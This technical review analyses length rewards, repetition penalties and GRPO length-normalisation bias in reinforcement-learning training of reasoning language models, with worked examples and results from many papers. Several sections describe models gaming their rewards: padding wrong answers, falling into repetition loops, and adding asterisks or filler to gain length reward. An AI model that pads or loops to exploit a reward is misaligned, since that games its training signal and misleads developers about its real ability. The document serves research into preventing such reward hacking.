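A discount factor determines how far back a reward counts. With a factor γ, a reward that arrives l tokens later is multiplied by γ^l. If γ is 1, every earlier token receives the full amount. If it is 0.99, the amount halves about every 69 tokens. PPO normally has a single discount factor, so Yeo and colleagues modified the training library OpenRLHF to allow one for each kind of reward:

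$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l}\sum_{m} \gamma_m^{\,l}\, r_{m,t+l} - V(s_t)$$

Here m is the kind of reward (the cosine reward or the repetition penalty), r is the reward at a given token, and V is the second network's prediction.

As an illustration, take an answer of 10,000 tokens in which the last 4,000 are a repetition loop and each of them carries a penalty of −0.05. The discounted penalties add up as follows:

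| Position of the token | γ = 1 | γ = 0.999 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens before the loop | −200 | −18 | −0.0002 |
| first token of the loop | −200 | −49 | −5 |
| last token of the loop | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

Without discounting, a sensible step early in the chain gets a penalty of 200 points for a loop that began thousands of tokens later. This penalty far outweighs all other rewards, which lie between −10 and +2. The second network can subtract some of this penalty if it predicts the loop, but its predictions are imperfect. With a discount factor of 0.99, the early step gets almost none of the penalty, which falls instead on the tokens where the model enters the loop and fails to leave it.

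With a discount factor of 0.99, the total penalty counted at any token can never exceed 0.05 / (1 − 0.99) = 5 points, which makes the penalty weak against very long loops. A wrong answer that grows from one third of the maximum length to two thirds gains exactly 5 points from the cosine reward, which Yeo and colleagues did not discount. A loop of about 4,800 tokens can therefore offset its penalty, and a longer one can score higher than stopping early. A loop of 200 tokens, by contrast, receives a penalty of 4.3 points where it begins and gains at most 0.2. The weakness against long loops fits Yeo and colleagues' observation that they needed a stronger penalty when accuracy was low.

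The reward for correctness needs the opposite treatment, because it arrives once, at the end of the answer, and a good idea may come thousands of tokens earlier. With a discount factor of 0.99, a step 500 tokens before the end receives less than 1% of the reward. Yeo and colleagues found that the model then gave up on approaches quickly. It also used "alternatively" more often as it got worse, although the word had become rarer when the model padded its chains. In a printed extract, the model keeps returning to the equation p(p(x)) = x, each time with a "wait" or an "alternatively", without making progress.

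They compared six combinations of discount factors on the Llama model. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the last column is the average of the other four.

| Correctness factor | Repetition factor | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro-1k | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fine-tuned only | – | 50.4 | 3.5 | 20.6 | 32.4 | 26.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 55.7 | 5.0 | 25.7 | 34.5 | 30.2 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 58.0 | 4.6 | 26.0 | 36.5 | 31.3 |
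| 1 | 0.99 | 57.8 | 3.8 | 24.5 | 33.3 | 29.9 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 53.5 | 2.1 | 19.5 | 30.7 | 26.5 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 55.2 | 1.7 | 18.5 | 32.0 | 26.9 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 47.9 | 0.2 | 15.6 | 25.5 | 22.3 |

Discounting the correctness reward clearly hurts performance. A discount factor of 0.999 cancels nearly all of the average gain from reinforcement learning, and a factor of 0.99 leaves the model worse than before training on all four benchmarks.

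The case for discounting the repetition penalty is weaker. A factor of 0.999 beats no discounting on three of the four benchmarks, but 0.99, which Yeo and colleagues used in most of their other runs, is slightly worse on average than no discounting. These differences are small. On AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, the gap between 5.0% and 3.8% is about a third of a problem. Each row also appears to come from a single training run. The evaluation averages over at least four random seeds, which reduces the noise in measuring one trained model but does not measure how much a second training run would differ.

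### Rewarding correct answers for length

Yeo and colleagues also tried other end values for the cosine reward. In one run, the reward for a correct answer rose from 0 to 10 with length, and a wrong answer that finished within the limit got 0 at any length. Chains became far longer, and benchmark accuracy fell somewhat because the model became less able to finish within the context window.

This happened with the repetition penalty switched on, at the usual −0.05 per token. The penalty applies only to text that repeats a 40-token sequence, and here each additional token of non-repeating text raised the reward for a correct answer. A repetition penalty therefore can't replace a limit on length. The paper does not describe what the longer chains contained, so some of the added text may have been useful checking.

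The explosion in length also suggests that the training code did not use the formula as printed. The printed formula would have given 10 points to the shortest correct answers in this run and none to the longest, and it is hard to see why the chains would then have grown.

Two further runs changed only the rewards for correct answers, which earned between 5 and 6 points in the first run and between 9 and 10 in the second. The chains were longer in the run with the lower reward. Yeo and colleagues interpret this as learned risk aversion, in which the model stops only when it is confident enough that answering has a positive expected value. At half the maximum length, a wrong answer loses 5 points. A correct one earns 5.5 points in the first run, so the model would have to be at least 48% sure. In the second run, a correct answer earns 9.5 points, and the model would have to be about 34% sure.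 With the standard reward of 1 to 2 points for a correct answer, it would have to be 77% sure.

A simpler possible explanation is that training frameworks usually rescale advantages, as Yeo and colleagues mention in another context. When correct answers earn more, the gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers grows while the part of the reward that depends on length stays the same, so length has less influence after rescaling. Both explanations predict longer chains when the reward for correct answers is low, and these two runs can't distinguish them.

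Yeo and colleagues trained the Llama model with windows of about 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, using the cosine reward, the penalty and the same number of training samples each time. The 8,000-token window gave the best results. They conclude that a model needs more training to learn to use a larger window. However, the cosine curve stretches with the window, so the runs also differed in how much reward an extra token earned. At the curve's steepest point, an extra token in a wrong answer earned 0.0026 with the 8,000-token window and 0.0011 with the 16,000-token window.

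## Phi-4-reasoning-plus and later runs that reused the method

In April 2025, two months after Yeo and colleagues described the cosine reward, Microsoft released Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a 14-billion-parameter model trained with a modified version of it. Microsoft's version rewarded long wrong answers much less and stopped rewarding extra length at 3,702 tokens, but the model's answers kept growing well beyond that. Smaller teams tried similar rewards and penalties in 2025 and 2026, and their runs give some idea of how strong a repetition penalty can be before it does more harm than good.

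### Microsoft's reward

*Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes two stages of training. The researchers first fine-tuned Microsoft's Phi-4 on 1.4 million questions with chains of thought written by OpenAI's o3-mini, producing Phi-4-reasoning. They then trained that model with GRPO on mathematics problems, using 64 problems per step and eight answers to each.

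An answer could have up to 31,744 tokens. The reward for a correct answer of L tokens is 1.0 up to 25,600 tokens and then falls to 0.5 at the limit. The reward for a wrong answer rises from −1.0 to −0.5 over the first 3,702 tokens,

$$R_{\text{wrong}} = -0.5 - 0.25\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi L}{3702}\right)$$

and stays at −0.5 from there on.

| Length in tokens | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
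| close to 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1,851 | 1.00 | −0.75 |
| 3,702 | 1.00 | −0.50 |
| 25,600 | 1.00 | −0.50 |
| 28,672 | 0.75 | −0.50 |
| just under 31,744 | 0.50 | −0.50 |

Padding a wrong answer raises the reward much less than it did under Yeo and colleagues' original settings. Going from 2,000 to 12,000 tokens raises the reward from −0.72 to −0.5, about an eighth of the gain from solving the problem in 2,000 tokens. Under the original settings, the fraction was more than three quarters.

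Two format rules override these values. An answer without an end marker, usually because it reached the length limit, gets −0.5, and one that misuses the markers around the chain of thought gets −1.0. A chain that stops midway at the limit has both faults, and Abdin and colleagues don't say which value applies. If it is −0.5, a model that would fail anyway loses nothing by running to the limit, whereas under the original cosine reward it could lose ten points.

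The repetition penalty looks for 5-grams that occur more than five times in an answer:

$$R_{\text{rep}} = -\max\left(\frac{\#\{\text{5-grams with frequency} > 5\}}{\#\{\text{5-grams}\}},\ \frac{\text{highest frequency of any such 5-gram}}{\#\{\text{words}\}/5}\right)$$

The first fraction is the share of heavily repeated text. The second is larger only for very short loops, such as a single word written over and over. The final reward combines the two parts:

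$$R_{\text{final}} = \tfrac{8}{13}\,R_{\text{accuracy}} + \tfrac{1}{13}\,R_{\text{rep}}$$

As an example, take a wrong answer of 10,000 words, with one token per word for simplicity. The first 5,000 words are a normal attempt, and the rest is a 50-word passage written 100 times. About half of all 5-grams belong to the loop, so the first fraction is 0.5. The second is 100 / 2,000 = 0.05. The repetition term is therefore −0.5, and the final reward is (8/13)(−0.5) + (1/13)(−0.5) = −0.346. (This assumes that the first fraction counts every occurrence of a 5-gram. If it counts each different 5-gram once, the loop hardly registers, and the reward is −0.312.)

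The same answer without the loop would have scored −0.308, so the loop lowers the score by 0.038. A wrong answer that stops at 2,000 tokens without repetition scores −0.442, lower than the looping one. A long wrong answer that repeats one 50-word passage from beginning to end scores −0.385, the same as a wrong answer of about 2,470 tokens without repetition. Shorter wrong answers without repetition score lower than that.

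In GRPO, the penalty's effect also depends on the other answers in the group. Suppose all eight answers are wrong and longer than 3,702 tokens, and one contains the loop. Their rewards then differ only by the penalty, so the looping answer gets an advantage of −2.65, however small the penalty is. But if two of the eight answers are correct and the loop makes up half of one of them, the clean correct answer gets 1.78 and the looping one 1.68, so training reinforces both almost equally. The penalty therefore works best on questions the model always fails, where Yeo and colleagues' reward had encouraged repetition the most, and does very little about padding in correct answers.

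### Longer answers and higher scores

According to Abdin and colleagues, 90 training steps, or roughly 6,000 problems, raised accuracy on AIME by more than 10 points, and further steps brought no gain. They chose the checkpoint with the best score on AIME 2024, which probably inflates that score a little. In their full evaluation, the gain on AIME 2024 was smaller, from 74.6% to 81.3%. AIME 2025 is a better test because it took place after they had finalised their training data, and they averaged 50 runs. Accuracy on it rose from 63.1% to 78.0%.

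The improvement was mostly in mathematics. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, accuracy fell from 53.8% to 53.1%, unsurprisingly, since the reinforcement learning used no programming problems. Averaged over the reasoning benchmarks, the new model's answers were about 1.5 times as long as Phi-4-reasoning's. On calendar planning, mazes and two other kinds of puzzle, the extra length did not raise accuracy.

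During training, AIME accuracy correlated strongly with answer length and only weakly with the reward. The correlation with length is limited evidence of a link, because any two quantities that both rise during a run will correlate. Wrong answers grew faster than correct ones, and more answers hit the length limit as training went on, which flattened the reward curve. Entropy showed no sign that the model was becoming too certain of its next token. The report does not track repetition during training, but loop rates for the released Phi-4 models are discussed later.

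### What the length reward can explain

Abdin and colleagues attribute the faster growth in the length of wrong answers to their reward, which encourages the model to think longer when it is wrong. This can explain only part of the growth. Wrong answers of 4,000 and 30,000 tokens get the same reward, and a growing share of answers reached the limit of about 31,000 tokens, so much of the growth must have happened where the length reward was flat.

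The reward could still have had an indirect effect by teaching the model not to stop early on problems it finds hard, a habit that might carry over to answers that were already long. However, a model first trained on o3-mini's chains of thought probably gives few wrong answers below 3,702 tokens on competition problems, so it would have had few chances to learn this habit.

Other explanations don't depend on a length reward. Correct answers to hard problems tend to need a lot of working, so reinforcing them makes answers longer, as happened with DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Also, as the model learns to solve the easier problems, the ones it still gets wrong are harder and take longer, so the average wrong answer gets longer even if the model writes no more on any given problem. Finally, Microsoft's version of GRPO averages over the tokens of each answer separately, which weakens the penalty on each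 token of a long wrong answer. The next section covers that effect.

A second run with a flat reward of −0.5 for all wrong answers would distinguish between these explanations, but the report does not include one. Phi-4-reasoning-plus is good evidence that answer length and accuracy in mathematics can both increase in a run with a length reward, but weak evidence that the length reward caused either increase.

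### A linear reward that ran into the limit

Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, mainly studied how to train models on mathematics without knowing the correct answers. For comparison, they also reproduced the linear reward of Chen and colleagues, L/L_max plus a correctness term, which requires known answers. By step 54 of training with this linear reward, 52.9% of the answers were truncated and accuracy had dropped sharply.

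Chen and colleagues had already attributed their own drop in accuracy to truncation, and this run adds a figure from a second team. The reward and the low token limit help explain why so many answers were cut off. With a penalty of −1 for an incorrect result, a wrong answer that runs to the limit scores 1 − 1 = 0, the best score a wrong answer can get. The limit in these experiments was also only 3,072 tokens, so answers did not have to grow much to reach it.

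The label-free reward gives 1 point if the answer contains valid mathematics in a box, whether or not the result is right. The length part rises from 0 to 1 at half the maximum length, then falls to −1 at the maximum. With this reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 56.8% on three benchmarks, against 53.0% with a reward for correct answers. The difference includes two AIME problems out of 30, and on a Llama-based model the reward for correct answers did better, at 38.7% against 35.7%. Still, the label-free method clearly worked much better than one might expect from a reward that doesn't depend on correctness.

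When Xin and colleagues moved the peak to the maximum length, so that the reward never fell, answers quickly grew to the limit again. With the peak at 80% of the maximum, the average was 57.4%, the best of the settings they tried. Having the reward fall near the limit therefore seems to matter more than exactly where the fall begins.

They checked for repetition by measuring the longest passage that occurs twice in an answer, as a share of the answer's length. This share fell within the first 15 steps and then stayed low, which they take as evidence against reward hacking. But they also print an answer to a question about dog walkers in which the model keeps writing that it will solve the problem "step by step again" and repeats the same two lines of algebra. The measure is averaged over 500 problems, so it can stay low even if a few answers loop. They report it for their own reward and the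 correctness reward but not for the linear reward, so it's unclear how much of the text in the truncated answers was repetition.

### Gazal-R1

In *Gazal-R1*, Adly, Samy and Fawzy (2025) describe a 32-billion-parameter medical model that the company TachyHealth released in June 2025. They fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on medical reasoning and then trained it with GRPO on multiple-choice questions.

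They first tried to control length with a penalty for overlong answers. The average answer fell from about 1,428 tokens to 245, then rose to 465, and some of the short answers were badly written or contained apparent hallucinations. They then switched to the cosine reward. Answers grew gradually, but the model began to repeat phrases, which raised its score, so they added a penalty for repeated 3-grams that applies when the repeated share passes a threshold.

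Around step 526, with all these rewards in place, the model started putting double asterisks around nearly every word and adding meaningless filler, and its reasoning became inconsistent. The episode showed up in the repetition penalty, and the model recovered with further training. Adly and colleagues do not explain the asterisks. The asterisks may have been another way to make answers longer, because they add tokens without adding words, and the penalty counts sequences of words.

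This is a second observed case of repetition under a cosine reward, in a different field and a much larger model than Yeo and colleagues' Llama. The report describes the repetition but gives no frequency for it and no comparison of runs with and without the penalty. The whole GRPO stage changed the scores on four medical benchmarks by between −0.4 and +2.3 points, so there is little change to attribute to any one part of the reward.

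### A penalty that cost accuracy

Huang, Zhang and Cardie (2025), in *HAPO*, compare runs with and without a repetition penalty. To reward short answers, their method stores the length of the shortest correct answer found so far for each question, gives correct answers a bonus for being shorter than that, and takes reward away from longer ones. In an additional experiment on a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, they also subtracted the fraction of the answer's tokens that belong to a repeated 3-gram. This penalty can reach 1, which equals the reward for a correct answer.

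| Benchmark | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty | Tokens without penalty | Tokens with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.08% | 73.57% | 661 | 404 |
| MATH500 | 81.05% | 73.05% | 2,978 | 2,782 |
| AIME 2024 | 26.56% | 17.71% | 8,171 | 6,996 |

The penalty shortened the answers but also lowered accuracy by 5 to 9 points. On MATH500, accuracy fell by 8 points even though answers became only 7% shorter, so the reduction in length alone probably doesn't explain the loss.

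A more likely reason is that the penalty can rank a wrong answer above a correct one, which Huang and colleagues had designed their original reward to prevent. Suppose a correct answer is a third longer than the shortest one found so far, which lowers its reward by 0.5, and 60% of its tokens belong to repeated 3-grams. Its reward is 1 − 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. A short wrong answer has no length penalty, and if 5% of its tokens belong to repeated 3-grams, its reward is −0.05, so training favours it. Correct answers to hard problems are long and repeat many expressions, so they are the most likely to be ranked below wrong ones. This fits the larger losses on MATH500 and AIME.

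Huang and colleagues suspect that the penalty was too strong. They suggest longer n-grams and a smaller weight, but did not test either. Longer n-grams seem more promising. A smaller weight would prevent many wrong rankings, but whenever the two answers they sampled for a question were otherwise equal, GRPO would still push just as hard towards the less repetitive one.

### Penalties that are too weak or too strong

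A repetition penalty has to subtract more from a padded answer's reward than the padding adds, while subtracting almost nothing for ordinary mathematical writing. Microsoft's penalty mostly spares ordinary writing, because few useful phrases occur more than five times, but it doesn't always outweigh the reward from padding. HAPO's penalty subtracts too much for ordinary writing because it treats any three-token sequence that occurs twice as a fault, and its large weight makes this worse.

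Penalties disclosed in 2026 differ on the same two points. *OmniVL-Guard* (2026), which trains a model to detect forged images and text, subtracts the repeated share of 3-grams, up to a full point, with no threshold. Its penalty is somewhat milder than HAPO's because it doesn't count the first copy, so a passage written twice loses about 0.5 instead of the full 1.0 under HAPO's formula. Nie and colleagues penalize repetition only when the repeated share exceeds a set threshold, which leaves room for normal restatement.

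*ReasonXL* (2026), on reasoning in German, French, Italian and Spanish, penalizes narrower kinds of repetition: sequences of up to five tokens repeated back to back, single tokens that make up more than 15% of the text, and runs of the same character. The penalty has a weight of 0.3. Its formula divides by the square root of the length instead of the length itself, so an answer four times as long with the same share of repetition gets twice the penalty, up to a cap. This makes it harder to hide a loop in a long answer, but the penalty would miss a repeated paragraph entirely.

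*Logics-STEM*, an 8-billion-parameter model from January 2026, is the clearest recent case of a length reward combined with a repetition penalty. Correct answers get the full length score at any length, while wrong answers get a score that rises from 0 to 1 between a minimum and a maximum length. The reward multiplies this score by a factor that shrinks as n-grams repeat. If padding doubles a wrong answer's length score but halves the factor, its reward stays the same, so the penalty grows with the length reward it is meant to offset. If the factor were simply the ratio of distinct n-grams to all n-grams, and the minimum length were zero, a wrong answer's reward would be proportional to its number of distinct n-grams. That is close to rewarding distinct text, which did not work when Wang and colleagues tried it, as a later section explains.

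With a context of 64,000 tokens, the reinforcement learning stage of *Logics-STEM* raised accuracy from 85.62% to 87.08% on AIME 2025 and from 71.46% to 74.79% on HMMT 2025, another mathematics contest. Accuracy on AIME 2024 stayed at 90.42%. The stage also included new questions and a correctness reward, so these gains are weak evidence of the length reward's own effect.

Liquid AI, which makes small models for phones and laptops, applied an n-gram penalty only early in reinforcement learning. Its *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking*, from January 2026, reports the share of test prompts on which the model got stuck in a loop after each stage of training. The share was 14.98% after fine-tuning, 4.32% after a stage that used looping answers as examples of what to avoid, and 0.36% after reinforcement learning. Most of the drop therefore came before the penalty. Reinforcement learning then cut the rate twelvefold,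 although parts of that stage other than the penalty may have contributed.

Six months later, Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* described using reinforcement learning to prevent loops as costly and dependent on carefully calibrated rewards. Penalties applied during sampling also need careful calibration. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) found that DRY, a popular decoding penalty, lowered reasoning accuracy by up to 14.2 points. The drop came from the part of DRY's formula that depends on the length of the repeated text.

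## Length pressure that comes from the training algorithm

Chains of thought can grow longer, and even become repetitive, when the training reward does not depend on length. One cause is that GRPO averages its update over the tokens of each answer separately, so each token in a wrong answer is penalized less when the answer is longer. Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning-plus with this version of GRPO, so the effect may explain some of the growth that the model's length reward cannot.

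### A penalty spread over more tokens

Leaving aside the limit on how far one update can go, GRPO moves the model in the direction

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{A_i}{L_i}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i}\nabla\log\pi(y_{i,t})$$

Here G is the number of answers in the group, A_i is the advantage of answer i and L_i is its length. The last term is the change to the model that makes token t of that answer more likely. Each token therefore has a weight of A_i / L_i. If four of eight answers are correct, the advantages are +1 and −1, which gives these weights:

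| Answer | Length in tokens | Weight per token |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 1,000 | −0.001 |
| Wrong | 4,000 | −0.00025 |
| Correct | 1,000 | +0.001 |
| Correct | 4,000 | +0.00025 |

The weights of a whole answer add up to +1 or −1 at any length, so it may not be obvious why this favours long wrong answers. The reason lies in the choice between stopping and going on. Suppose a failed argument has reached 1,000 tokens. The model stops there with probability p, and otherwise continues to 4,000 tokens and is still wrong. Training then changes the log-odds of stopping in proportion to

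$$p(1-p)\,(w_{\text{stop}} - w_{\text{continue}}) = p(1-p)\,(-0.001 + 0.00025) = -0.00075\,p(1-p)$$

This difference is negative, so the model learns to stop less often, even though continuing never led to a better answer. For a correct argument the signs are reversed, and the model learns to stop sooner. With equal weights the difference would be zero. The calculation does not depend on what the additional 3,000 tokens contain, so repeated text has the same effect as a new attempt.

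When all eight answers to a question are wrong, their advantages under an outcome reward are zero regardless of length, so the bias affects only questions that the model sometimes solves. Length rewards, by contrast, are most dangerous on questions the model never solves.

In Microsoft's run, each token in a 30,000-token wrong answer would have less than a seventh of the weight of a token in a 4,000-token wrong answer with the same advantage. This difference could cause wrong answers to keep growing even where the length reward was flat.

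### Dr. GRPO

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* described this bias in March 2025 and proposed a correction called Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right". It removes two divisions, the one by the answer's length and the one by the standard deviation of the rewards:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\big(r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)\big)\sum_{t=1}^{L_i}\nabla\log\pi(y_{i,t})$$

The code still divides the sum over tokens by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens. Every token of a wrong answer then counts equally, however long the answer is.

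The second change also affects explicit length rewards. In the earlier example with the linear reward, the padded wrong answer had an advantage of 2.65 however small the length term was. Without the division by the standard deviation, its advantage is 0.44, or 0.04 if the length term is ten times smaller. For comparison, a lone correct answer under a plain outcome reward gets 0.875. So a developer who uses Dr. GRPO can keep a length reward weak by giving it a small weight, but this doesn't work in plain GRPO on questions where every answer is wrong.

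PPO's formula does not divide by length, but *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* found that all five open-source implementations it checked do. The paper suggests that programmers carried the division over from pretraining, where it is harmless because every text fills a context of the same fixed size. One of the five was OpenRLHF, the library that Yeo and colleagues modified for their experiments. Unless they also changed this part of the code, the resulting bias may have helped push their chains of thought past the context window under a plain reward.

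The correction makes every token count equally, so a 10,000-token answer has ten times the influence of a 1,000-token one with the same advantage. Giving both answers the same total influence means dividing by length again, which brings back the bias. *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates* (2026) cites a July 2026 preprint by Ding and colleagues whose title states that unbiased and length-invariant training is impossible with outcome rewards. Dr. GRPO also removes the pressure towards brevity in correct answers. If a model solves a problem and then pads its solution, training reinforces every token of padding at full strength.

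### Growing length as a sign of reasoning

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers grew longer as its accuracy rose. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* argues that GRPO's bias may have caused part of this growth, which many researchers took as a sign that the model was learning to reason. In its experiments on Qwen2.5-1.5B, with MATH problems and an outcome reward, answers grew longer as the reward rose under both GRPO and Dr. GRPO. Under GRPO they kept growing after the reward had begun to level off, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth. The model trained with Dr. GRPO also gave substantially shorter wrong answers on five benchmarks.

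When a Llama model with three billion parameters was trained with GRPO, its accuracy and answer length rose together, as R1-Zero's had. With Dr. GRPO, much of the growth in length disappeared. The paper also tested R1-Zero on 500 MATH questions. R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, but answers with reflection were not necessarily more accurate.

Answers also grew under Dr. GRPO while the reward was rising, so the bias doesn't explain all growth. It better explains growth that continues without any gain in accuracy, especially in wrong answers. A small measurement in *R$^2$PO* (2026) fits this pattern. On 100 school mathematics questions, wrong answers grew from 281 tokens early in GRPO training to 295 later, while correct ones stayed at 212.

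In *RL in Name Only*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that the way GRPO spreads the advantage over tokens is the main reason answers get longer. They compared GRPO with two versions of a simpler method on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. In both versions, the model answers questions, a program marks the answers, and training raises the probability of the correct ones. The second version also lowers the probability of the wrong ones.

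With GRPO and the version that used wrong answers, the model's wrong answers first became shorter and then much longer. When the model trained on correct answers alone, correct and wrong answers stayed about the same length. This agrees with the formula, in which only answers with a negative advantage create pressure to lengthen.

But the model whose answers did not grow also learned less. It solved 53.6% of the test puzzles, compared with 71.4% for GRPO and 65.9% for the version that used wrong answers. As with Phi-4-reasoning-plus, some of the difference in length may arise because the problems a better model still gets wrong are harder, so the comparison doesn't establish that the bias was the main cause.

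Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, found that removing the bias hardly affected their results. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 either on correct answers only or on wrong answers only, and tested it with output limits of 32,768 and 8,192 tokens. The model trained on wrong answers lost more accuracy under the tighter limit. Since GRPO's bias makes wrong answers longer, it was an obvious suspect, so they repeated the experiment with an unbiased version of GRPO:

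| Training | Loss on AIME 2024 | Loss on AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, wrong answers only | 5.26 points | 4.76 points |
| GRPO, correct answers only | 3.75 points | 2.41 points |
| Unbiased, wrong answers only | 4.90 points | 4.24 points |
| Unbiased, correct answers only | 3.70 points | 2.56 points |

The general pattern is the same, which is what Mu and colleagues wanted to check. But they compared accuracy, not answer length, so the experiment is weak evidence against a length bias. The accuracy lost under a tighter limit indirectly indicates how often a model needs more than 8,192 tokens. By that measure, the gap between the two kinds of training narrowed from 1.5 to 1.2 points on AIME and from 2.4 to 1.7 on AMC. This is the direction expected from a length bias, but most of the gap remained.

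### Why GSPO can shorten answers

Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO; Zheng and colleagues, 2025) also divides by length, but it can make answers shorter. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) attribute this to how GSPO limits the size of an update.

Both algorithms compare the current model with the slightly older one that wrote the answers, and ignore text whose probability has already moved far enough in the desired direction. GRPO applies this test to each token, while GSPO applies it once per answer, using an average over all the tokens, and so keeps or ignores the whole answer. Trainers commonly allow probabilities to rise further than they may fall. In the experiments of Liu, Yin and colleagues, the limits for the average were 0.25% upwards and 0.2% downwards. Training pushes the probability of correct answers up and that of wrong ones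 down, so with a tighter downward limit, more wrong answers than correct ones reach their limit and are ignored. The correct answers then dominate the update, and dividing by length favours the short ones.

This happened when they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, on questions about charts, diagrams and science. Its answers kept getting shorter under GSPO but grew longer under GRPO with all other settings the same. Their correction, LUSPO, multiplies each answer's contribution by its length, which cancels the division by length.

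Two text models did not collapse under GSPO, but their answers grew more slowly than under LUSPO. After training, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 2,611 tokens with GSPO and 3,940 with LUSPO, while the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B averaged 6,757 with GSPO and 11,014 with LUSPO. LUSPO also raised accuracy on AIME 2024, from 11.8% to 14.7% for the smaller model and from 76.7% to 83.6% for the larger one. The reward included no bonus for length, only a deduction for answers close to the length limit.

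Removing the same division shortened wrong answers in the Dr. GRPO experiments but lengthened answers here. The two results are compatible if wrong answers drove the change in length in the first case and correct answers drove it in the second. Liu, Yin and colleagues treat the faster growth in length as a sign of greater ability, an interpretation that *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* warned against. The higher accuracy gives their interpretation some support, but they did not measure how much of the additional text was repetition. In the experiment the next section describes, the distinct-context ratio fell under both GRPO and GSPO.

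They argue that the direction depends on accuracy. The preference for short correct answers is stronger when most answers are correct, and the preference for long wrong answers is stronger when most are wrong. But the number of correct answers can't be the whole explanation, because the advantages in a group always add up to zero. With six correct answers in eight, each correct one gets 0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73, so the totals are about 3.5 and −3.5. Something else must upset the balance, such as GSPO dropping more wrong answers than correct ones.

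Their own evidence on difficulty is that the vision-language model's answers grew longer, even under GSPO, when they added harder mathematics problems to its training data. This fits the claim about accuracy, but they offer the simpler explanation that harder problems need more reasoning, so the outcome reward favours longer answers.

A reward can also contain a hidden preference about length. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) trained a model on a learned score that was lower for longer answers. Even among correct answers, the score fell from 0.92 for the shortest to 0.61 for those just below the length limit. Training on this score made answers 35.2% shorter. Removing progressively more of the score's dependence on length changed the result to a 4.2% decrease, then a 12.8% increase, and finally a 33.6% increase with the full correction.

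### Two runs in which answers stopped ending

In *ERPO*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2027) report a result that is hard to reconcile with the simple account of the bias. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on MATH problems, with a limit of 2,048 tokens and a reward only for correct answers. Besides their own method, they tested three ways of averaging the update. Plain GRPO divides by each answer's length, Dr. GRPO divides by a constant, and a version they call DAPO-style divides by the total number of tokens in the batch. The last two both count every token equally.

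Both versions that don't divide by each answer's length went wrong late in training. The table compares steps 201–300 with the last 100 of about 1,055 steps. The overall averages can be calculated from the other two rows by counting each truncated answer as 2,048 tokens.

| | DAPO-style, early | DAPO-style, late | Dr. GRPO, early | Dr. GRPO, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated answers | 6.8% | 47.5% | 6.6% | 46.0% |
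| Average length of answers that ended normally | 672 | 494 | 668 | 497 |
| Average length of all answers | about 770 | about 1,230 | about 760 | about 1,210 |

Answers that ended normally became about a quarter shorter. The overall average still grew by about 60% because nearly half of all answers never ended, so the increase doesn't show that the model was learning to think for longer. Some of the shortening may be a selection effect, since answers that would once have ended after 1,500 tokens may now have run to the limit.

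On the benchmarks, about 40% of the final models' answers hit the length limit. Fewer than 2% of those were correct, compared with about 14% of the answers that ended normally. Average accuracy was 11.1% for the DAPO-style run and 10.5% for Dr. GRPO. Plain GRPO reached 13.0%, and its truncation rate in evaluation stayed below 8%.

These runs show that, even with no length reward, a model can lose the ability to finish its answers, and that removing GRPO's division by length does not reliably prevent runaway answers. They don't show that removing it caused the problem, because the two failed versions each ran only once, with the same random seed, while plain GRPO ran three times.

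One possible explanation is that large negative updates destabilised the model. When every token counts equally, a truncated answer has about four times the total influence of a 500-token answer, and nearly all of that influence is negative. Yu and colleagues did not test this explanation. They kept truncated answers in the update, whereas some trainers leave them out. They also did not measure repetition, so the endless answers may have been loops or just rambling.

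### A model that kept repeating its answer

In a run from September 2026, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (*ROSS*, 2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on mathematics by reinforcement learning. They describe no reward for length, but the model often reached a conclusion, put it in a box as instructed, and then wrote the boxed answer repeatedly. In one case it repeated the number 106 until it ran out of tokens.

Across three sets of competition problems, 84.5% of its answers contained at least five boxes, and the average was 628. Between 68% and 74% of answers reached the limit of 16,384 tokens. Doubling the limit to 32,768 barely changed average accuracy, which was 52.1% before and 51.6% after. The limit therefore wasn't holding accuracy back, and the extra tokens mostly prolonged the repetition.

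The figures also imply that many looping answers were marked correct. At most 32% of answers ended before the limit, but 52% were correct, so at least 20% of all answers ran to the limit and were still marked correct. Truncated answers in the *ERPO* runs were nearly always wrong, but here the model had often solved the problem before it began to loop.

If the program that graded answers during training was equally lenient, a correct answer followed by hundreds of copies earned the same reward as the correct answer alone. The reward would then have done little to discourage the copies, and training would have reinforced them along with the solution when other answers in the group were wrong. This is only a possible explanation, since Zhang and colleagues did not test the cause. They also don't report how often the model repeated itself before reinforcement learning, or whether the training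 update divided by answer length.

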